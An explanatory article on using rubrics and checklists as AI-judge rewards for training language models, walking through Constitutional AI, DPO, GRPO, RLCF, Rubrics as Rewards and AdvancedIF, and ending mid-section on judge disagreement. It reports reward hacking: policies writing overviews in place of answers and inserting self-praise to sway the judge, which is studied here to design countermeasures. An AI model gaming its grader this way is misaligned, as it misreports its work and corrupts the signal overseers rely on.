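# Rubric and checklist grading as a way to fix how instructions are read during training

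## How a judge's reading of an instruction becomes the training target

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust it with feedback on the quality of its answers. For some tasks, a program can supply the feedback by comparing an arithmetic answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Most requests, such as one for a tactful letter of condolence, cannot be checked this way, so developers often have a second AI model read the instruction and the answer and return a score.

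The scoring model has to interpret the instruction before it can score a response. In the request "Explain blockchain to my grandparents in under 150 words," the word limit is clear, but "to my grandparents" could mean everyday vocabulary, a warm tone, or both. The model in training will learn to follow whichever interpretation the scoring model uses.

Rubric and checklist grading is an attempt to settle such questions in writing before scoring starts. A rubric is a list of requirements, often weighted, that a grader marks an answer against. Each requirement is an item, and a checklist is a rubric whose items are all yes/no questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and names four properties that distinguish a rubric from an overall mark. Its criteria are explicit and structured, they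 divide into separate units, and a grader can verify each unit independently.

### The training loop

The model in training is the policy, and the model that grades it is the judge. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. The judge scores the answers or picks the better of two. An update rule then changes the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The user's wishes affect the update only through the judge's grading, and so only as the judge interpreted them.

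*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early and influential version of this loop. The goal was to train a harmless assistant from about ten written principles, without human labels for harm. A partly trained model wrote two answers to each of a set of harmful prompts, and an AI judge answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. The researchers combined the judge's choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, a network that scores answers, and used its score as the reward. Bai and colleagues describe this stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model, so the policy learned the principles only as far as the judge's interpretations matched them.

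He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare the process with law, where a statute has effect only through the courts that apply it. They point out that a judge applying the rule "minimize harm" could count only physical injury or could also include emotional and reputational damage, and the policy would learn something different in each case. They also put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a fictional epidemic lockdown, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. Told later that time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good.

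Two update methods recur in work on rubrics. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, without a separate reward model. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, using the starting model as a reference point, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

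Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that work), and each answer receives a reward. The update then promotes or demotes an answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

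GRPO and DPO both train on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an answer's advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how its score compares with those of the other answers to that prompt. If a judge marks every answer ten points too low, training is unaffected, because GRPO subtracts the average score and DPO uses only the order of the two answers. A misreading matters when it shifts some scores more than others, so that a worse answer ranks above a better one or the gaps between scores change.

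### Noise, drift and exploitation

A policy can learn to misinterpret an instruction during training for several reasons, and these require very different remedies.

Some of the variation in judges' scores is noise. A judge may give the same answer 70 out of 100 once and 80 the next time, and two judges may differ without either having a consistent bias. Averaging reduces this noise. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which presents a training method based on checklists, reports taking the mean of 25 scores from the judge for each checklist item. Noise makes learning less efficient, but by itself it doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction.

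The intended reading is what the user meant by an instruction, or what the people who wrote a principle meant by it. Interpretive drift is a systematic move of the rewarded reading away from the intended one. For example, a judge that always takes "to my grandparents" to mean "affectionately" makes the same error each time, so the mean of 25 scores will be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

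He and colleagues looked for such leanings in five openly available models, using 56 rules adapted from the principles for Anthropic's Claude models. They asked each model whether conversations complied with a rule, once without guidance, once with instructions to read the rule narrowly and once with instructions to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, although for a few rules, most of them gave narrower readings.

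This tendency is not necessarily an error, since the people who wrote the rule may have meant it broadly. The experiment compares the models' readings with one another and with two styles of interpretation, but it does not establish which reading the writers intended. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they read a rule correctly. He and colleagues found plenty of disagreement in their panel, but five judges that shared the same misreading would have agreed with one another.

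Reward hacking is a separate problem, because it can happen while the judge's reading stays the same and only the policy changes. A model hacks the reward when it raises the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that in early experiments with checklist rewards, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the blockchain request, such an answer might promise a short, friendly explanation without technical terms but never explain anything. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a general requirement to every checklist that, among other things, the response address the request directly.

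Drift and exploitation can look alike in the finished policy, and a bias in the judge gives the policy something to exploit. A rough way to tell them apart is to run the judge on a fixed set of answers that the policy did not write. A bias should show up there too, but an exploit may not, because ordinary writers seldom produce the odd answers that a policy learns to give after thousands of updates toward a higher score.

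### From general principles to written items

Part of the appeal of Constitutional AI was that people could read its principles. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of preference labels, and Bai and colleagues observed that nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. A list of about ten principles is easy to read, but it leaves a great deal to the judge. One principle told the judge to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and people who agree on that principle may well disagree about which of two answers satisfies it. Bai and colleagues called their selection of principles fairly ad hoc, made for research purposes, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop it.

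In 2024, researchers began to measure how well models follow instructions by splitting each instruction into small questions. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which has eight questions, requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with a set prefix, followed by a two-sentence summary. A subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them until both agreed that every question was clear and covered a single requirement. Grading was strict. If even one review ran to two sentences, the answer to the question about review length was "no". A model's score was the share of all requirements it met.

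Qin and colleagues then had three experts grade the same answers twice, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and later with the yes/no questions. The experts agreed more often on the questions, especially for the harder instructions. This is good evidence that decomposition reduces scatter between graders. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the experts all worked from the same questions and would have shared any mistake in them.

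TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in the same year, replaced the expert writer with a language model that produces a checklist directly from the instruction. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such methods, classes TICK as single-step generation. Chen and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with each other substantially more when they had TICK's checklists.

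In 2025, researchers moved from measuring models with rubrics and checklists to training models with them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward for GRPO in medicine and science, and the checklist method with the 25 scores turned its results into preference pairs for DPO. Chen and colleagues list an earlier method, from 2024, in which Mu and colleagues broke desired safety behaviour into small propositions and combined them into a reward, but the survey dates the large-scale use of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026.

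The hope behind this work, as Gunjal and colleagues state it, is that a judge can apply a rubric the same way to every new answer instead of interpreting the instruction afresh each time. People can also inspect a rubric, which they cannot do with the inside of an ordinary reward model. A user who thinks the judge has misunderstood the reference to the grandparents can find the line at fault and change it.

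Whoever writes the rubric items still has to choose how to read the instruction, and the directions given to that writer make a large difference. *EvalAgent* (2025), a paper on finding unstated criteria, includes two prompts for generating checklists. One limits the model to constraints that the instruction explicitly mentions. The other also allows "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". TICK's prompt, reproduced in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), also contains the more permissive wording and suggests between two and eight questions in most cases.

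For the blockchain request, the strict prompt would probably yield an item on the word limit and another such as "Is the explanation suitable for the user's grandparents?" The second item is faithful to the instruction, but the judge must still decide what suits grandparents. Qin and colleagues had the same problem in the easier half of their test. An instruction to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews produced the item "Is the generated questionnaire helpful for hotel guests to write hotel reviews?", and they concede that graders would struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

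The permissive prompt allows a writer to ask instead whether the answer avoids unexplained technical terms, which a judge can check with far less guesswork. This is an implicit requirement, one the instruction may demand without stating, so the writer has guessed what the user wanted. The guess seems safe in this case. An item that demands a warm tone is a riskier guess, and the user never sees either item.

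### The weighted score

A list of verdicts has to become a single number before it can serve as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues give each item a weight, count it as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and compute:

score = sum of the weights of the items met ÷ sum of all weights

The division makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or total weight. With positive weights, the score lies between 0 and 1. If all weights are equal, it is the share of items met. If the only item is "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail reward commonly used for mathematics and code.

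Suppose a rubric writer produces four items for the blockchain request and weights them on the scale Gunjal and colleagues used in their training runs, with 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. The policy has written two answers. Answer A is correct and warm but full of jargon, and is 140 words long. Answer B is correct, warm and plain, and is 165 words long.

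| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains blockchain correctly | 1.0 | met | met |
| Contains no unexplained technical terms | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Stays under 150 words | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Has a warm tone | 0.3 | met | met |
| Score | 3.0 in total | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 2.3 / 3.0 = 0.77 |

Answer B wins even though it breaks the word limit, the only limit the user gave as a number. The answers differ only on plain vocabulary and length, so the result depends on which of the two has more weight. With equal weights, each answer meets three of the four items and they tie at 0.75. If the rubric's writer had made the word limit essential and plain vocabulary important, the scores would swap and A would win by 0.77 to 0.67. The judge's verdicts on the items are the same in all three cases.

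In DPO, B would become the preferred answer and A the dispreferred one. In a GRPO group of just these two, B would receive a positive advantage and A an equally large negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages the same whether the scores differ by 0.10 or 0.90. Larger groups, such as the 16 answers per prompt that Gunjal and colleagues sampled, preserve more of the relative distances between scores. If many of the policy's attempts resembled A and B, it would learn to exceed the limit whenever that leaves room to explain a term. A user who wanted the text to fit on a printed card would call that a failure to follow instructions, while one whose grandparents give up at "distributed ledger" might not notice the extra words.

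## Training on checklist scores, step by step

The blockchain example compared two answers, but a training run makes such comparisons for thousands of instructions. Before it starts, the researchers have to decide who writes the checklist items, what the writer sees, how the judge grades and which comparisons to train the policy on. Three projects from 2025 made these decisions differently, and each could allow a misreading at a different step.

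### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

In July 2025, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). The researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that had already been trained to follow instructions. The training instructions came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers left out non-English, toxic and longer conversations and generated checklists for 130,000 instructions.

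The researchers defined a checklist so that an answer is acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every question. A checklist therefore has to cover most of what matters (comprehensiveness), or a bad answer could pass, and every item has to follow from the instruction (naturalness), or a good answer could fail. They also wanted each item to be objective and to cover only one aspect, because earlier work had found that rewarding bad answers by mistake often harms training more than failing to reward good ones.

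The paper tests two ways of writing the checklist items. In direct extraction, a language model reads the instruction and lists its requirements, as in TICK, but the items may merely repeat the instruction in pieces. In the second method, four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, producing answers that range from poor to decent. A model with 72 billion parameters then reads these answers and writes a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the blockchain request, a weak answer might open with a lecture on cryptography, which would suggest an item that a writer with only the instruction might never have thought of.

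To compare the two methods, the researchers generated both kinds of checklist for the InFoBench instructions. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500.

| Quality of the checklist | From failures, rated by hand | Direct, rated by hand | From failures, rated by GPT-4o | Direct, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
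| Objectiveness | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| One aspect per item | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

The researchers describe the trends in the two evaluations as consistent, but the comprehensiveness results point in opposite directions. Rating by hand, the researchers scored the checklists drawn from failures higher than those from the direct method (82 against 74), while GPT-4o scored them lower (64.8 against 69.2). This may be because GPT-4o also rated the harder half of the instructions. GPT-4o may also rate checklists leniently or inattentively, since it gave the direct method 98.6 for keeping to one aspect per item, while the researchers gave it 68. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which method leaves out fewer requirements.

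Naturalness is the measure most relevant to whether a checklist captures the intended reading, and the direct method scores higher on it in both evaluations, by 1.0 point and 2.9 points. The gap is small, and a plausible cause is that the other method turns flaws in a weak model's answers into checklist items. The user may not have minded some of those flaws, but the policy still has to avoid them. The researchers therefore got items that were more objective but slightly less faithful to the instruction.

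#### The universal item

Every checklist also included one item that didn't come from its instruction, added because the policy had written overviews instead of doing the task in early experiments. An overview could score well because it can touch on every point in a checklist, and an item writer who assumes the policy will do the task has no reason to write an item requiring it.

The extra item requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and to match the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". The researchers gave it the maximum weight of 100. They took the idea from an earlier team that had met a similar problem and added three hand-picked instructions for its reward model.

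This item breaks the researchers' own rule of one aspect per item. It also brings back some of the discretion that a checklist is supposed to remove, since the judge must again decide how friendly an explanation for grandparents should be. The same considerations appear at the top of the judge's prompt for every other item, although the prompt ends with an instruction to focus on the question at hand. The researchers report no run without the universal item, so their support for it comes from what they saw in those early experiments.

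#### From verdicts to preference pairs

For each instruction, the policy generated two answers. The 72-billion-parameter model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist item 25 times, and the researchers averaged those 25 scores.

Language models are poor at counting letters or checking for exact words, so the researchers added code for such items. They asked a model to write a short Python function whenever a program could settle the item exactly. They told it to leave everything else to a fictional "reliable and cheap" human expert, and suggested declining 95% of the time. Code is suitable for checking whether a text contains any Arabic, but not whether a history curriculum includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a writer can express that in many ways. A function's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of that number and the judge's mean score.

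Because the two scores are averaged, a failed code check cannot override the judge's score. Suppose the code gives the 165-word blockchain answer 0 for breaking the word limit, but the judge misjudges its length and gives it 80. The item scores 40, so the answer gets partial credit for a limit it broke. In other cases, the judge's score corrects for a mistake in the code. One user wanted a sentence translated into Spanish, and the function for "Is the generated text in Spanish?" gave full marks both to a good translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. The judge, grading the checklist, gave the first 95.2 and the second 0.

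The weighted average of the item scores decided which answer in a pair was better. Before training, the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item. This filter can keep pairs whose winner depends on the weights, like the two blockchain answers, which differed completely on jargon and on length but by only 0.10 overall. Selecting by overall difference instead barely changed the results under mild filtering, and both versions did badly when the researchers discarded 90% of the pairs.

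Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, while DPO training took roughly three hours. Using three scores per item instead of 25 cut grading to 32 hours. The version with fewer scores did about as well on two benchmarks, but on a third it did worse on constraints about content and situation. The researchers suggest that steadier scores help most with difficult, ambiguous constraints.

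#### Results against reward models and a plain judge

The researchers trained the same policy on preferences from other graders. Two were reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which had learned from preference data to score answers. Another was the same 72-billion-parameter judge with a nearly identical prompt and 25 scores, but no checklist.

The five benchmarks are IFEval, FollowBench, InFoBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, and its strict score here counts only the prompts where the model met every constraint. FollowBench adds constraints level by level, and its hard score also requires an answer to satisfy all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give the model general requests and use an AI judge to compare its answers with a GPT-4 model's answers.

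| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title claims more than these figures support. Both reward models beat RLCF on AlpacaEval, Skywork by 8.6 points, and Skywork was also slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Correcting for answer length narrows Skywork's AlpacaEval lead to 4.4 points. RLCF's advantage is that it didn't lower the score on any benchmark, while each alternative lowered scores on at least two. It raised the strict IFEval score by only 0.1 points, though it raised the looser score by 2.3.

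The plain judge's row is the most relevant to interpretation because the same model does the grading with and without a checklist. Its preferences made the policy worse on all five benchmarks without a checklist but improved it with one. Code explains only part of the difference, since RLCF without the programs still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the plain judge. In the translation example, the plain judge gave 100 to both the correct Spanish and the gibberish.

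The way the items were written also affected the policy. With directly extracted checklists, the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3, and the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5, below the starting model's, while the InFoBench score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that training may depend on detailed, objective items, or that items drawn from failures may give an already well-trained policy information it couldn't get from the instruction.

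RLCF helped the base version of the policy, which lacked Alibaba's instruction training, less than imitation did. RLCF raised its hard FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, while simply training it to imitate WildChat answers raised the score to 55.8. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader picks the answer that people preferred, checklist scores did worse than Skywork, with the largest gap on safety (71.4 against 93.0). The researchers say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

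### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, worked with medical and scientific questions, where a rubric writer can get the facts wrong as well as misjudge what the user wants. So they gave the writer a trusted reference answer to each question as a guide. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote them for about 20,000 scientific ones.

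The rubric writer had to produce 7 to 20 items, each a single sentence that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. It sorted them into essential, important and optional items, plus "pitfalls" for common mistakes. The average rubric had 7.5 items.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), then recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric makes both steps essential items, one of which requires a clear recommendation of about 150 over four hours.

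A judge can check that item without any medical knowledge, which removes most of the room for interpretation. But the item also trains the policy to give one starting dose, and an answer that recommends another would fail an essential item even if that dose were equally defensible. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer that the reference answer was not necessarily exhaustive, but in this case the writer used its dose. Any misreading in the reference answer would pass into the rubric in the same way.

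They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the comparison below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each response a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of grading item by item.

#### What the source of the rubric changed

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues held back 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others. With the physicians' rubrics, they could compare human-written and generated rubric items on the same training prompts.

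| Reward during training | Score on the held-back conversations |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics did much better than the plain overall mark, but a judge given a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the reference-answer baseline, yet the difference is 0.3 points, which is too small to conclude much from. A fairer reading is that a rubric and a reference answer each give the judge information it lacked, and that the best result came from using the reference to write the rubric.

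For these medical questions, the choice of model to write the rubrics made less difference than whether it had reference answers. Without them, rubrics from six different models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, and those from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than those from one with 32 billion. None matched the 35.9% reached with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers.

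Training on the generated rubrics written with references also led to a score 1.1 points higher than training on the physicians' own. This is encouraging because physicians wrote the test rubrics too, which might have favored their training rubrics. It doesn't show that the generated items match the physicians' items, which is a question for a later section. GPT-4o-mini graded the models both in training and on the test. If it tends to read physicians' items too generously, a policy could learn to benefit from that in training and then score well on the test for the same reason.

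In a further experiment, keeping only the essential rubric items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the lesser requirements helped. Removing the pitfall items left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the rubric writer could not anticipate the policy's mistakes, since doing so often requires human intuition and expertise. RLCF's writer had less need to predict mistakes because it could read actual failures before writing.

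#### Why one list for every prompt did worse

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on the same four items for every prompt: the answer should be free of factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. This policy did worse than those trained on rubrics for individual prompts. The researchers' explanation is that a generic list misses what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes common in answers to it.

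GRPO makes the problem worse because it uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If most of the 16 answers to the bicarbonate question are fluent, complete and fairly short, and the judge cannot identify the right dose, they will get nearly the same reward and the policy will learn little. A checklist item that specifies the dose lets the judge give different rewards to answers with right and wrong doses.

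*QUBRIC*, a 2026 paper from Amazon by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, distinguishes constitutive items from presupposing ones. A judge can grade a constitutive item using only the item and the answer. For example, the item might require the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A presupposing item requires a "scientifically accurate explanation" of the expansion without stating it, so the judge has to know what it is. All four generic items are presupposing. A policy trained on them learns the judge's idea of accuracy and helpfulness, much as a policy trained with Constitutional AI learns the judge's reading of a principle.

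### AdvancedIF and RIFL

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark and a training method from Meta in November 2025. The ACL conference on computational linguistics published the work in July 2026 (*AdvancedIF*, 2026). The project used human experts for several steps where the other two projects had relied on a model.

The benchmark has 1,645 conversations in three groups. Some contain a single message with at least six instructions. Others require the model to follow instructions from earlier turns, and the rest test whether it obeys a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives before the user's first message. Each conversation has a rubric of up to 20 yes/no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

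The same expert wrote the final prompt and the first version of its rubric, which other people then reviewed. This is as close as any of the three projects came to recording the intended reading, because the person who gave the instruction also stated what it required. But the experts were told to avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions, which makes grading cleaner but excludes many of the instructions that two sensible readers would interpret differently.

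#### A trained writer and a trained judge

Experts could not write rubrics for the whole training set, so He, Li and colleagues trained a model to do it. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models, on several thousand expert rubrics. This raised its agreement with experts from 0.639 to 0.790 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model adds items to the experts' rubrics or misses some.

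The judge was another copy of Llama 4 Maverick. Human annotators had graded answers against rubrics, recording a verdict and a reason for each item. For example, one rubric for a list of hikes required headers in bold, italics and underline, and the annotator failed an answer whose headers were only bold. The judge was first trained to imitate these gradings on about 5,000 prompts. In a second stage, on about 14,000 prompts, its reward was the share of items on which its verdict matched the annotator's.

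| Judge | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick without extra training | 0.515 |
| After imitating expert gradings | 0.656 |
| After the second stage | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

This is the only one of the three projects that used human verdicts on individual items to correct the judge's reading. The judge improved a lot, but with an F1 of 0.728, its verdicts still differ from the experts' on many items. The verdicts of o3-mini, the benchmark's judge, also differ from the experts' on many items, so every AdvancedIF score includes some misjudged items.

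The training method is called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning, or RIFL. The policy, also Llama 4 Maverick, received a reward of 1 if an answer met every item and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward led to a score of 58.1 on the benchmark, compared with 53.6 for a reward equal to the share of items met.

#### Items against self-praise

In early runs, the policy learned to influence the judge by adding self-praise to its answers, such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which the judge sometimes treated as evidence. He, Li and colleagues then added two items to every rubric. The first checks that the answer is free of odd artifacts, such as a long self-evaluation, and the second checks that it is complete, with the last sentence not cut off.

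These items resemble RLCF's universal item, but they affect the reward far more because RIFL's reward is all-or-nothing. A single remark in an answer about its own quality can reduce the reward to zero if the judge notices it, whereas an answer that fails RLCF's universal item still earns credit for everything else.

He, Li and colleagues say that the two items fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a comparison of sample answers. In one example, the prompt was for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the two items followed each joke with a note in brackets explaining which requirements it met, then repeatedly revised one joke and reprinted the whole set. The policy trained with them wrote only five jokes.

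Their evidence that the trained judge resists manipulation better than the untrained one is of the same kind. A user asked for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the untrained judge wrote an invitation, disputed its own count of exclamation marks and rewrote the text several times until it reached its length limit. The policy trained with the trained judge wrote a single clean invitation, which the researchers present as the good example, but it contains ten exclamation marks. A short program like those used in RLCF would have caught this error.

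#### The 6.7-point gain

RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1. The largest gain was on system prompts, from 42.4 to 51.5. On MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The IFEval score, already close to 90, rose by 0.1.

The biggest improvement, 6.7 points, came on the benchmark most like the training data. The same contractor, Surge, supplied the experts for the benchmark, the training prompts and the rubrics used to train the rubric writer. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how one group of experts writes instructions and rubric items, though the MultiChallenge results are some independent evidence that the gain is real.

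### What benchmark gains can establish

A higher score means that more answers passed the test's items, according to the test's judge. It doesn't show by itself that the policy learned the intended reading. If the training rubrics and the test rubrics share a misreading, a policy that adopts it will improve on the test. RLCF's results also can't show whether the users behind the WildChat instructions would have disliked some of the items written for their instructions, because nobody consulted those users.

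The gains support the narrower conclusion that judges catch more obvious faults when they grade against a list than when they give an overall mark. The comparison between RLCF and the plain judge and the advantage of the bicarbonate rubric over four generic qualities are both good evidence for this. Both concern requirements that hardly anyone would dispute once they were written down. The experiments provide little evidence about disputed requirements, such as whether "to my grandparents" implies warmth.

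Training on rubrics does not always improve a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on rubrics for ordinary user prompts, and its scores fell on several tests. On AdvancedIF, measured here as the share of individual items met, it dropped from 82.2 to 81.2. It lost 3.6 points on IFEval and 2.4 on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, although it gained 4.3 on MultiChallenge. The researchers attribute the losses to the prompts. They argue that a request such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no rubric can list them, so the rubric writer resorts to vague items that judges cannot apply consistently.

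To fix this, they rewrote each prompt as a specific scenario with a narrower range of correct answers, and then wrote the rubric. The score on the difficult Arena-Hard prompts rose to 76.5, compared with 71.0 for the starting model, and AdvancedIF rose to 84.2, although IFEval stayed below its starting point. The obvious drawback is that this method helps fix an interpretation by replacing the prompt the user wrote with a less ambiguous one.

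Another option is to train on the experts' items, without a rubric writer. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for rubric grading, reports a small demonstration with the 402 single-message prompts from AdvancedIF. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four-fifths of them, and judging cost about $12. The average score on the training rubrics rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined, so training didn't stay stable even with good items.

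### Rubric rewards in released models

Other developers soon adopted the approach. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Its reward comes from rubrics, with each item given no credit, half credit or full credit. The paper cites both RLCF and Rubrics as Rewards for the idea of rewarding a model this way.

Less is public about the large general models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself to judge answers to open-ended questions, with a vote over several judgments to make the result more reliable. On RewardBench, a majority vote over six judgments raised the model's average score from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting reduces noise but still relies on the model's interpretation of the instructions.

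According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), more recent technical reports suggest that the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 used rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubric-guided training data and a reward model that writes out its judgments. GLM-5's developers list criteria for chat and role-play, including instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

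GLM-5's criteria, as the survey describes them, look more like a general list of virtues than items written for a single instruction. General lists were the weaker design in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only in part. It is unclear from the survey who wrote the criteria for these models, or whether anyone checked the judges' verdicts against what the writers meant.

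## Turning general principles into checkable rules

A user's request limits what an item writer has to consider. The word limit and the grandparents in the blockchain request apply to one answer, and the user could clarify either. But a principle such as "be cautious" covers every conversation the policy will have. In a medical question, caution might mean recommending a doctor. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, it might mean asking before deleting a file, and for a limerick it may mean nothing. The item writer has to anticipate all these cases, and no single instruction shows which ones the principle's authors had in mind.

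A principle also doesn't specify when it applies. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit check on whether a principle is relevant to a conversation, so the judge must decide that too.

### How often judges disagree about a principle

He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's instructions for choosing between two answers. They reworded each instruction as a requirement for a single answer. For example, an instruction to choose the answer that "most supports and encourages" freedom, equality and brotherhood became a rule that an answer "must support and encourage" them. Five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers in real WildChat conversations complied with each rule.

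For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most contested rule requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed about it in 94% of conversations, compared with 24% for the rule against torture and slavery.

The rewording may explain some of this disagreement. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. A judge comparing two spreadsheet formulas can call it a tie, but the reworded rule requires the judge to decide whether one formula "clearly recognizes" a right. One judge may say no because the answer never mentions equality, and another may say yes because nothing in it conflicts with equality. The judges generally leaned towards broad readings but still disagreed about cases like this.

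To measure the disagreement, He and colleagues used Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share p of the judges says that an answer complies, the entropy in bits is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With five judges split 3 to 2, p is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits. This is close to the worst possible result of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.72 bits and unanimity gives 0. The equality rule averaged 0.81 bits and 94% of conversations were contested, so the judges must have split 3 to 2 on slightly more than half of the conversations.

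The formula gives the same result whichever side has the majority, so entropy can identify rules that need attention but not the correct reading.

### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

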